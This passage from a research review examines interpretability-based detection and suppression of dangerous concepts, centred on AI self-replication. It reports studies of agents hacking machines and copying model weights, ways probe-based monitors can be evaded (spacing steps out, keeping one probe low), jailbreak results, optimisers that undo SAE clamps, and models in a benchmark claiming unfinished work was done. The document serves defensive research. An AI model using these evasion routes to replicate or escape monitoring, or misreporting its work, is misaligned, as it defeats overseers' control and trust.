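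The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, which is a problem for anyone who must find every trace of a concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked their case studies with other methods. A description can leave out a minor element of the activation without making the reconstruction much worse. In principle, the two copies could also come to rely on quirks of wording that a human reader would overlook. Nanda, in his review of the J-space paper, isn't fully convinced that the method detects a model's awareness of being tested, though he thinks it probably detects something. Compute is a further limit, since a second language model has to write a passage for every activation it describes. That is practical in an audit, but much less so for every token of every conversation.

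However, the descriptions can capture parts of a concept that the J-lens misses. In a forum comment, researcher Pranav Viswanath reported using Anthropic's tool on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to read the part of a concept outside the J-space. When he injected only that part, the model generated a denial that anything had been added, but the concept still affected its behaviour.

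## Can a combination such as self-replication be recognised when each part is harmless?

A model self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. International statements on AI safety often list self-replication among the few red lines that no AI system should cross, which makes it an obvious candidate for a no-go zone. It is a difficult candidate because almost every step is routine computer work, whereas some dangerous ideas, such as nerve agents, are distinct subjects.

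### How close models are to doing it

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues for the skills self-replication requires. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover four groups of skills: getting hold of a model's weights, running them on new machines, paying for this, and keeping the copies out of human control. Some tasks are plainly criminal, such as faking an identity document to get past a financial company's checks. Others are ordinary office work, such as opening an account with a cloud provider.

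In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, that number fell to 9. Every model failed the identity check. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but were improving rapidly. Some scores may have been too low, because models sometimes skipped tasks that seemed ethically questionable, or reported finishing work they had never started.

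RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication but not the whole process. According to AISI, a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each of them may still fail to put them together. Similarly, even if a detector built from parts finds every one, that doesn't establish that the model is replicating.

By 2026, researchers were testing the whole sequence. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May, reports how often AI agents broke into another computer and started a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, and a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, who was not involved in the study, was less alarmed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication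 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he called it "more a worm with a planner attached". Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer, and people have been writing them for decades.

In October, Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, without a data centre. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the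 end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The copies might take days to double in number, but there would be no central machine to switch off.

The tests were easier than real-world conditions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that they left out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the experiments don't show self-replication, because the controlling model ran on a different machine. These objections to the claim about TV boxes are fair, but they matter less for large models. Large models have now completed the whole sequence in both groups' tests, so a developer of a leading model can't assume that an attempt by the model to self-replicate would fail.

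### What turns ordinary work into replication

An agent that moves a company's own chatbot to a new data centre will copy the chatbot's weights, rent a server and start a program. These steps are dangerous only if the agent is copying its own weights without authorisation.

One of those facts is about how the file relates to the model that copies it, and the other is about whether the people in charge have allowed the action, so neither is an action that a probe could pick out.

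The "self" in self-replication is also hard to define. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, rather than its own, so a no-go zone around "copying my own weights" could have missed every successful copy. The developer could widen the zone to cover any model's weights, but engineers routinely copy models between machines, and an agent that couldn't help them would be much less useful.

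Whether an action is authorised is a fact about the world outside the network, so a probe can at best detect whether the model represents the action as authorised. If a forged email from the head of infrastructure leads the model to represent a transfer of its weights as approved, its activations may look the same as they would if the approval were real. Ordinary access controls are better here, because a company can list who may move the weights, and software can check that list without looking inside the model. Interpretability would be more useful when the model represents that it is acting against its instructions, which an access list would not record.

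### The binding problem

Suppose a developer has reliable probes for copying, deleting, model weights, customer data and rented servers. In one session, the agent copies its own weights to a rented server and deletes some old customer data. In another, it copies the customer data to a rented server and deletes an old set of its weights. All five probes fire in both sessions, but only the first session could be a step towards replication.

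Psychologists call this the binding problem, and the standard illustration uses coloured shapes. If a network represented a scene only by adding up concept directions, then "a green square and a blue circle" would give

h = d_green + d_square + d_blue + d_circle

and so would "a blue square and a green circle". A detector that works only from the strengths of these four concepts must give the same answer for both scenes, however sophisticated it is. Better probes for the individual concepts don't help, because the missing information is about how the concepts go together.

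Language models can usually tell the two scenes apart, so they must store that information somewhere. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for it by changing activations and observing how the model's answers changed. They found that the model attaches a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to the things that belong together. In simplified notation, the activations at the four words are

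green: d_green + b_1
square: d_square + b_1
blue: d_blue + b_2
circle: d_circle + b_2

The model can then identify the square's colour by finding the colour with a matching tag. Feng and Steinhardt observed this mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the open Pythia and LLaMA families.

This helps a defender, because it means the model's activations contain the relation. But an ordinary probe tests for a particular direction in one activation at a time. A binding detector has to compare activations at different places in the text and check whether the tag on "copy" matches the tag on "weights". It also can't look for a fixed tag, since b_1 may go with the weights in one conversation and with a shopping list in the next. Feng and Steinhardt also found that how easily the model can tell two tags apart depends on the distance between them. In a long session with hundreds of files, some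 tags may be so close that both the model and the detector confuse them.

A follow-up study, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), reports that activations also carry the order in which things appear in the text, whether or not anything connects them, and that this order affects binding. In a simple list of boxes and their contents, order and binding coincide because the first box goes with the first item. A binding detector trained on examples like these could learn only to match first with first. It would then fail on a log in which the agent mentions its weights at the top and copies them two hundred lines later.

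Both studies use short passages about things like boxes and shapes. Self-replication adds a relation those passages don't contain, between an object in the text and the model reading it. A model might represent "these weights are mine" with the same sort of tag, represent it differently, or not represent it at all.

### Joining detectors with AND

The simplest way to detect a combination is to build a probe for each part and raise the alarm only when all of them fire:

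alarm if p_copy > θ_1 and p_server > θ_2 and p_start > θ_3

Here each p is a probe's reading and each θ is its threshold. The rule is appealing because no single routine action triggers the alarm. The developer can also train each probe on ordinary server work, so the rule needs no examples of self-replication, which are scarce.

Detectors joined by AND can miss more cases than any one of them would alone. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose three detectors each catch 90 percent of the cases they should and fail independently. Joined by AND, they catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent. To catch 95 percent together, each would have to catch about 98.3 percent alone. Independence is a strong assumption. If all three fail on the same cases, the combination still catches 90 percent, but if no two ever fail on the same case, it catches only 70 percent. An attacker would prefer the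 AND rule either way, because keeping a single probe's reading low is enough to stop it from triggering.

False alarms should become rarer in the same way. If three detectors each flag 1 percent of harmless cases and their mistakes are independent, all three will flag the same harmless case one time in a million. In server work the mistakes clearly aren't independent, because someone who copies files to a new machine is probably about to start a program there, so the readings rise together. Most of these alarms would not be mistakes by the individual detectors, since all three parts really are present.

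The combination is harder to detect when its steps are spread over time than when they appear in a single prompt. An agent may copy a file in the morning and rent a server in the afternoon, so software has to store the earlier reading. If it keeps readings for only a few minutes, a model can avoid detection by waiting between steps. If it keeps them for a week, nearly every agent that maintains servers will have done all three things, and the rule will flag those agents for ordinary work.

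Scoring concepts separately has a related weakness. *TRACE*, the method from October 2026 that detects harmful content and then edits it, gives each concept a harmfulness score based on the harmful and safe responses in its training data. Concepts with positive scores count as harmful, and all others count as benign. The scores are one of the detector's inputs and also determine which concepts the method edits. If copying, renting and starting all appear mostly in safe responses, they will all count as benign. The detector might still detect harmful content from its other inputs, but the editing step would have no harmful concept to change.

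### Rules that switch steering on

Conditional activation steering, the method behind the "if hate speech or adult content, then refuse" rules, combines a condition with a response inside the model. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* uses two vectors. A condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, and a behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusing. The activation h at a chosen layer becomes

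h′ = h + f · α · v

where α sets the strength of the push. The switch f is 1 if h is similar enough to its own projection onto c, and 0 otherwise. For some layers the comparison runs the other way, so a search over layers, thresholds and directions picks the setting that best separates the training examples.

Lee and colleagues at IBM Research and the University of Pennsylvania developed the method and tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table covers four of their seven models and gives the share of harmful prompts each refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts each refused.

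| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | Refusal vector on only if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |

Without the condition, the refusal vector makes most of these models useless because they refuse nearly every prompt. Adding the condition lets them answer almost all harmless prompts while keeping most of the increase in refusals of harmful ones.

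Developers can also combine conditions. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and joined them with OR. They also reversed conditions with NOT, for example to make a model refuse everything except health questions. Adding AND to the switch would be easy, but the rules they demonstrate use OR and NOT because each of their categories is something a company might want to refuse on its own. If a developer joined "copies files", "rents servers" and "starts programs" with OR, the model would refuse ordinary work that involves any one of them.

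Two of their findings suggest that the method would work poorly on self-replication even with an AND. Restricting a model to a single category worked better when the category was far in meaning from the others. Hate speech has a clear boundary, and legal opinions have a less clear one. The boundary between self-replication and ordinary server administration is likely to be less clear than either, because the two use the same words for the same actions.

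The software also checks the condition too early for agents. It checks only once, while the model processes the prompt, and then steers either every later token or none. This is sensible for a chatbot and takes little compute. But an agent's prompt may just tell it to keep the company's website running, with nothing to detect until hours later. The check would have to run throughout the session, and each extra check could raise a false alarm.

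### One probe for the whole

A developer can train a single probe on complete examples of self-replication, with ordinary server work as negative examples, instead of combining detectors for each part. If the model has an internal signal for the whole activity, the probe may detect it without anyone having to specify how the parts fit together.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, developed a way of training probes that should suit complicated concepts. They train a nonlinear classifier on the activations at each layer and find which directions in activation space most affect its answer. Then they project the activations onto those directions and train a final classifier on the combined results from all the layers. The final classifier can therefore detect a concept that depends on several directions at once and develops over several layers. The method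 can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts, which helps when dangerous examples are rare.

It beat earlier activation-based detectors in most of the tests, but the nonlinear part contributed less than one might expect. In one test of spotting made-up answers using Llama 3.1 8B, the fully nonlinear version was right 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.5 percent for a version that used plain logistic regression at both stages. In a harder test, the scores were 68.4 and 61.4 percent, with a margin of error of several points.

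Beaglehole and colleagues also combined concepts, but to steer models rather than to detect combinations. They added a weighted sum of concept vectors to the activations at every layer, and got models to produce, for example, dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. This shows that a model can respond to two added concepts at once, but it doesn't give a defender a test for whether both are present. A sum of two readings can be high because both are moderately high, or because one is extreme and the other is zero. A text entirely about copying files could therefore cross the threshold for "copying plus servers" without mentioning a server. Capping each reading before adding them would fix this, but that is the AND rule again, which still doesn't capture who is copying what.

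Later results suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested the same kind of nonlinear probe on four models and 11 tasks. Averaged over all layers, the probe's accuracy on grade-school maths problems was above 99.8 percent for every model. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, it ranged from 78.5 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters to 91.8 percent for one with 70 billion. A developer would choose the best layer and do better than these averages. Even so, harmful requests vary much more in form than maths problems do, and self-replication is closer to harmful requests in this respect.

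Developers will also have to stage most of their examples of self-replication. If the model always represents these examples as tests, the probe may learn to detect tests rather than self-replication.

### Is harmfulness the wrong shape for a linear probe?

A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, so it can recognise a concept only if the dangerous cases lie on one side and the harmless ones on the other. Some combinations can't be separated this way. Suppose an alarm should sound whenever an agent's actions don't match its orders, either because it made a copy nobody ordered or because it didn't make one that was ordered. If "ordered" and "copied" are the two axes of a graph, these two cases sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the two harmless corners. A simple AND, where only the case with both features is dangerous, doesn't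 have this problem because a line can cut off a single corner.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that the same is true of harmfulness in general. When they plotted the activations of jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts, the boundary between them was curved. In their tests, existing methods that edit activations let many jailbreaks through, and they attribute this to the curved boundary.

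They support this with a theorem about erasing harmful concepts. Let X be the activation and Z the label that marks it as harmful or harmless. According to the theorem, of all the ways to change X so that it carries no information about Z, the least damaging is to replace every activation with the same average value. That would destroy everything the model represents, so if the theorem were true, nobody could remove a harmful concept without destroying everything else too.

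As stated, though, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the harm label is stored in one number of the activation, and the other numbers are unrelated to it. Replacing that number with its average removes all information about the label and leaves the rest intact, so clean erasure is possible and does less damage than averaging everything. How far real models depart from this case is an empirical question, and the plots are only modest evidence. A boundary that looks curved in a two-dimensional plot may be straight in a space with thousands of dimensions. The methods may also have failed against jailbreaks simply because they had no examples of those disguises to learn from.

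Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent succeeded, which counts against the strong version of the claim but not against a weaker version that covers only jailbreaks.

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that is interesting whether or not the theorem holds. Their method, COCA (short for concept concentration), changes the model rather than the probe. It trains the model to reason about a request in writing, list the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe, and only then answer or refuse. Naming the danger is meant to bring the scattered evidence for it into one place, where a linear method can find it. In tests on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, COCA made activation-editing methods much more resistant to jailbreaks, including unfamiliar kinds, and the models remained good at maths and programming.

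Having the model write down what a request involves has an advantage over separate probes for recognising combinations, because the description can cover the whole request and not just its parts. For example, a model trained with COCA writes "evading law enforcement" when asked about ways to avoid the police. A model might likewise write "copying myself without permission" when no single step in its plan is suspicious. But this relies on the model reporting its reasoning honestly, which is a reasonable assumption when a user is trying to misuse the model and a much less reasonable one when the plan is the model's own.

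### An AND that a model learned by itself

Models combine concepts all the time, so a defender could also find and use a combination that a model has already learned. Anthropic researchers described one such combination in November 2025, among preliminary results that they asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and the model got all of them right. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. The model was giving wrong answers rather than refusing to answer.

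It hadn't lost track of the right ones, either. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in 93 percent of cases. The trouble came afterwards, in the attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. An attention head gives each earlier position a score:

score = q · k

The query q comes from the position where the model is about to answer, and the key k comes from the earlier position, such as one of the two options. Both vectors are sums of contributions from features, so the score is a sum of products, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so each pair acts as a logical AND, affecting the score only when both of its features are active.

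Normally, a feature for needing an answer pairs with the feature for correct answers, and the head attends to the right option. Under harmful pressure, another pair competes with it. This pair combines key-side features that detect harm in the text with a query-side feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", because it also becomes active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Together they lower the right answer's score, often below the wrong answer's. The pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs.

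To test this explanation, the researchers steered the model away from the refuse-and-redirect feature, and accuracy rose to 93 percent. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

Turning down the other half of the pair, the harm-detection feature, on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy. Turning it up on the wrong answer worked better, bringing accuracy to 81 percent, presumably because both options then looked harmful. Goel and colleagues suspect that the model's assessment of harm is spread over many features and layers, so suppressing one leaves the rest in place. They also found that part of the interaction came from the error term.

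A trained network can make one concept count only when another is present, and researchers can find where it does so, which is encouraging for no-go zones. But the combination of harm detection and refusal was not a feature in its own right, so someone reading a list of features would have found both and no sign that they acted together. To learn which combinations a model responds to, a defender has to examine the interactions between features, and there are vastly more pairs of features than features.

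The example is also easier than self-replication because one of the two features already stands for harm, so the model had recognised the danger before it computed the AND. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but the model had presumably learned to be careful about those subjects too. These results don't show that a model would form a similar link between copying, servers and its own weights, none of which is a warning sign alone. Steering a single feature also undid nearly all of the effect, which is convenient for researchers but would also help an attacker who has the weights.

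### Rare events and false alarms

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer had a good detector for self-replication, the detector would still have to find a few real cases among an enormous number of harmless ones.

The following numbers are invented, but not absurd for a large AI company. A service handles a billion requests a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. The detector catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It therefore blocks 95 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones, so that only one block in about 10,500 is justified. In general, the share of blocks that are justified is

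share = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

where r is the share of requests that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When r is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent would catch five more cases a day and leave the million wrongly blocked requests as they were.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Justified blocks |
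|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in about 10,500 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in about 106 |
| 0.00001% | 100 | 1 in about 2 |

Lee and colleagues' conditionally steered models refused between 1.8 and 6.8 percent of harmless prompts. Some of those refusals would have happened without steering, but steering added at least 0.2 percentage points, or two million requests a day in this example. In a test of 500 harmless prompts, one prompt is 0.2 points, so the test can't measure a smaller increase. To be reasonably confident that a false positive rate is below 0.001 percent, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless test cases with no false alarms. Those cases would also have to resemble real server work, because a detector for self-replication will rarely raise a false alarm on recipes and poems.

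The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Ending an agent's session halfway through a migration could leave a company with a broken website, whereas sending the session to a second, slower check uses only some computing power. If the second check also catches 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirms only 0.1 percent of the first one's false alarms, about one confirmed alarm in 12 will be real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are probes on the same model. A check based on access records would be more independent.

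A developer can also run the detector only on requests from agents that could reach a model's weights, which most chatbot requests have no way of doing. If only one request in 10,000 comes from such an agent, and all 100 dangerous requests are in that group, the detector has 100,000 requests to examine each day instead of a billion. The same detector, with its original false positive rate of 0.1 percent, would block about 100 harmless requests along with the 95 dangerous ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be justified.

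## What happens when a concept is suppressed while the model runs?

After a detector finds a dangerous concept, the software has to change the model's activations so that the concept loses its effect, without disrupting the rest of what the model is doing. Most published experiments use open models with 2 to 10 billion parameters.

### The arithmetic of steering

The simplest operation subtracts a fixed amount of the concept's direction d, a vector of length 1:

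h′ = h − α d

The developer chooses α, and the same amount comes off whether the concept is strongly present or absent. Projection measures how much of the concept is there and removes exactly that:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Afterwards h′ · d is zero for every input, so a probe along d finds nothing. Clamping works on one SAE feature. The software replaces the feature's strength f_i with a chosen value k, rebuilds the activation, and adds back the error term, the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything except feature i cancels, which leaves

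h′ = h + (k − f_i) d_i

Setting k to zero turns the feature off. A negative k pushes the activation further, to a value the feature could never produce, because an SAE's features are never negative.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the dangerous concept is the direction d = (1, 0). The concept's strength, h · d, is 3, and projection leaves (0, 4). Subtraction with α = 3 gives the same result here, but it turns (0.5, 4), which contains little of the concept, into (−2.5, 4). Clamping to zero depends on how accurately the SAE measures the feature. If it measures a strength of 2.5 instead of 3, the result is (0.5, 4), and the model can still use the remaining 0.5.

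The projection also weakens a harmless concept along u = (0.6, 0.8). Its reading falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, a loss of 36 percent. The loss is always (h · d)(d · u), so it grows with the overlap between the two directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by less than 0.02, so suppressing nerve agents should do almost nothing to a model's knowledge of opera. It would probably do more damage to the model's knowledge of pesticide chemistry, which is closely related to nerve agents.

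A developer can protect a chosen harmless concept by moving the activation only at right angles to that concept's direction. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng et al., 2025), a method for making models refuse harmful requests, uses a version of this idea. In the example, moving h to (0, 6.25) brings the dangerous reading to zero and leaves the harmless one at exactly 5.0. But the activation moves by 3.75, compared with 3 under plain projection, and a third concept along (0, 1) rises from 4 to 6.25. The more the harmless concept overlaps with the dangerous one, the farther the activation has to move. If the overlap between d and u were 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would have to move by about 9.6, more than three times as far as under plain projection.

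All of this assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength and that the effects of two directions add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both assumptions. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's strength. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, and their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is typical. However, Hewitt doesn't accept that vectors from SAEs or from averages are any more natural. The paper's advice to expect complicated responses to an intervention and to test it thoroughly is sound. A developer who has tested a suppression at one strength can't safely assume that it will behave similarly at double that strength.

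### Early experiments

In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a study of 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers turned each feature up and down and measured the model's bias and general abilities. Its abilities held up within a moderate range but fell beyond it, sometimes until the model was unusable. Some features that appeared to concern gender bias also changed the model's age bias, an off-target effect that the researchers could not have predicted from the texts that activated those features. Steering one feature, for neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little apparent loss of ability.

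In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found features that mediate refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and turned them up. This made the model harder to jailbreak, even in attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, but lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

The clearest success for projection removed a safety behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that refusal depended on one direction in each of 13 open chat models. When the researchers projected that direction out at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but otherwise changed little. Projection can therefore suppress one behaviour with few side effects. But refusal is a single habit that developers train into a model late, and there is no particular reason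 to expect the knowledge in years' worth of virology papers to lie along one direction too.

Researchers mostly test whether suppression works on knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are called "proxies" because they cover knowledge that is close to hazardous, or that hazardous work builds on, so that publishing them doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent. A successful intervention lowers the score towards that level while scores on ordinary subjects stay the same. A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since a confused model also scores about 25 percent.

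In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested clamping on the biology questions, using two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters. Clamping a single biology feature could make the model fail some of the questions with few side effects outside biology. Covering more topics required clamping several features at once, and the side effects then matched or exceeded those of RMU, a standard method that changes the model's weights.

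They also found that setting the features to zero didn't work. The features had to be set to negative values, which they never take when the model runs normally. If the features had carried the knowledge, removing them should have been enough, so this suggests that the clamp worked at least partly by disrupting the model whenever biology came up. Disruption may be fine for a company that wants to stop a chatbot from answering, but it is very different from removing the concept from the model.

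In early 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) compared steering with prompting as ways to make Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, across hundreds of concepts. A language model graded each answer on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these made the whole score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method, and SAEs did poorly.

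That result is weaker evidence against no-go zones than it looks, because the experiments added concepts rather than suppressing them, and they assumed a cooperative user. Later that year, Wu and colleagues also tested suppression in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Their trained steering vectors kept working under jailbreaks that defeated an instruction in the prompt. An attacker can write text that overrides an instruction, but text can't cancel the order to subtract a concept from the model's activations, although later experiments found other ways around the subtraction.

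### Clamping only when the subject comes up

Constant suppression makes the model worse for every user, so two studies from 2025 clamped features selectively, much as conditional activation steering does for refusals. *Don't Forget It!*, by Khoriaty and colleagues, clamped features in Gemma 2 2B only where they were active, and reported that the model got worse at WMDP questions while keeping most of its performance on harmless ones. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, by Muhamed and colleagues, made the decision once per prompt, clamping only if the share of tokens that activated the forbidden subject's features crossed a threshold. On WMDP, this method outperformed the leading methods that change the model's weights.

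Turning an intervention on only when a condition is met greatly reduces the average loss of general ability. If an intervention lowers general ability by 50 points when it is on, and it comes on for 2 percent of harmless prompts, the average loss is one point. But the whole loss falls on the people whose prompts trigger it. For a biology clamp, these are biologists, who get a model that is 50 points worse while other users see no difference.

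### What more safety costs

The most informative measurements of the trade-off come from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Apple and ETH Zurich. The team took 808 harmful requests and disguised each with 12 known jailbreaks. For training, they used only jailbreaks that leave the original request intact inside a longer text, so that they could compare the SAE features on the same words with and without the jailbreak around them. They kept the features that shifted consistently and steered the model by adding back the average shift.

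Written out, their intervention encodes the activation, changes the chosen features by fixed amounts, decodes the result and restores the error term. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, all of this collapses into

h′ = h + v

where v is one fixed vector that they can compute in advance. The SAE helps to choose v and then has nothing left to do. This is convenient, since running the SAE on every token took 13 to 29 times as long as the addition.

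The table gives two scores out of 100 for each model. Safety measures how little useful help the model gave with harmful requests. Utility is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. The middle column shows the safest setting at which none of the three test scores fell by more than 10 points. The last column shows the safest setting with no limit on how far those scores could fall.

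| Model | No steering (safety / utility) | Small loss allowed | Any loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

In the last column, Llama is almost perfectly safe but unusable. Its fluency is 0.0, and it doesn't give bomb instructions because it writes gibberish. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.2 to 64.4, because picking a letter doesn't require writing a sentence. Measuring side effects with MMLU alone would have shown little damage, which is a reason for caution about other claims that a suppression method preserves a model's abilities.

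Assogba and colleagues also tested a simple alternative to mild steering, a short reminder in the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. On Llama, the reminder reached a safety score of 77.3 with no loss of utility, better than mild steering on both measures. On the other three models, steering scored 3 to 7 points higher on safety than the reminder but reduced utility by 3 to 5 points, while the reminder caused essentially no loss.

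Steering looks better against an attacker who adapts. In one test, a second language model rewrote each request up to twenty times in response to the target's answers, which lowered unprotected Llama's safety score to 17.3. When the researchers allowed losses of up to 25 points on any one test, steering raised safety to 66.7 but lowered utility from 84.5 to 71.4. An ordinary steering vector, computed from the activations without an SAE, reached only 18.3 under the same limit. OpenAI's moderation filter reached 36.0 when it screened the prompts. The filter doesn't change the model, so it doesn't affect the utility score, but that score doesn't count harmless prompts the filter blocks by mistake.

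Earlier SAE studies may have done badly because they changed too few features. Assogba and colleagues often needed to change tens or hundreds. They deliberately ignored the features' descriptions when choosing which to change, which was probably wise, because automated descriptions link some of the most important features in Llama to musicians, healthy drinks and Java programming. Either the descriptions are poor or the features have more than one function, and in both cases a developer who searched the dictionary for "jailbreak" would have missed them.

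Surprisingly, all of the top 25 features become less active when the jailbreak is present. The intervention therefore restores activity that the jailbreak reduced, rather than suppressing a dangerous concept.

Other work makes steering easier to set up but does not remove the trade-off. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector can be used for steering. Shone and Dunlap found that, in open models, these vectors steered about as well as trained ones and required no labelled examples. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* (2026) reports that turning up a group of neurons still makes the model's writing worse, but switching a group off did not in the cases it tested. Nous Research can't yet explain the difference and has not covered mixture-of-experts models. If the difference holds up, it would help no-go zones, which mostly need to suppress concepts rather than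 amplify them.

Across these experiments, mild suppression does little damage to the model but blocks only some of the harm, while the settings that block nearly everything ruin the model. One geometric reason to expect this is that disguised requests differ from one another, so a fixed push has to be large to catch the most unusual ones, and every other activation receives the same push. The comparison between the two kinds of steering vector shows that choosing a better direction improves this trade-off, but no method in these studies comes close to eliminating it.

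### The part that the SAE leaves out

Suppose the developer accepts the drawbacks and finds a clamp that works on every test prompt. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested whether the suppressed behaviour could still be recovered. They left the clamp running and used an optimiser to search for a small change to the activations after it that would bring the behaviour back. To stop the optimiser from simply undoing the clamp, they kept its changes away from the directions used to compute the clamped features.

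The knowledge test used WMDP biology questions and counted only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which rules out lucky guesses. The clamp turned 91 correct answers into wrong ones. The optimiser restored 90 of the correct answers without changing the clamped features.

For refusal, the researchers clamped features that make a model decline, using 24 harmful prompts that the model answered without the clamp but refused with it. The optimiser removed the refusal in 23 of the 24 cases, and in all 43 cases on a second set of prompts. The restored answers were often poor, and only 15 of the 24 and 19 of the 43 stayed close to what the model would have written without the clamp. Clamping more features didn't help much, as the optimiser still succeeded in 42 of 45 cases.

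Cui and colleagues then split the optimiser's change into parts and replayed them one at a time. The part in the clamped features had no effect, and the part in all the other features had little. The part in the SAE's error term reproduced nearly all of the original effect. This happens because clamping adds the error term back unchanged, since discarding it would damage the model, so whatever the SAE failed to capture passes through the block.

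How worrying this is depends on who the attacker is, because the optimiser reads and edits the model's activations directly. A chatbot user can't do that, and a model doesn't do it to itself. Anyone who can do it could also delete the clamp.

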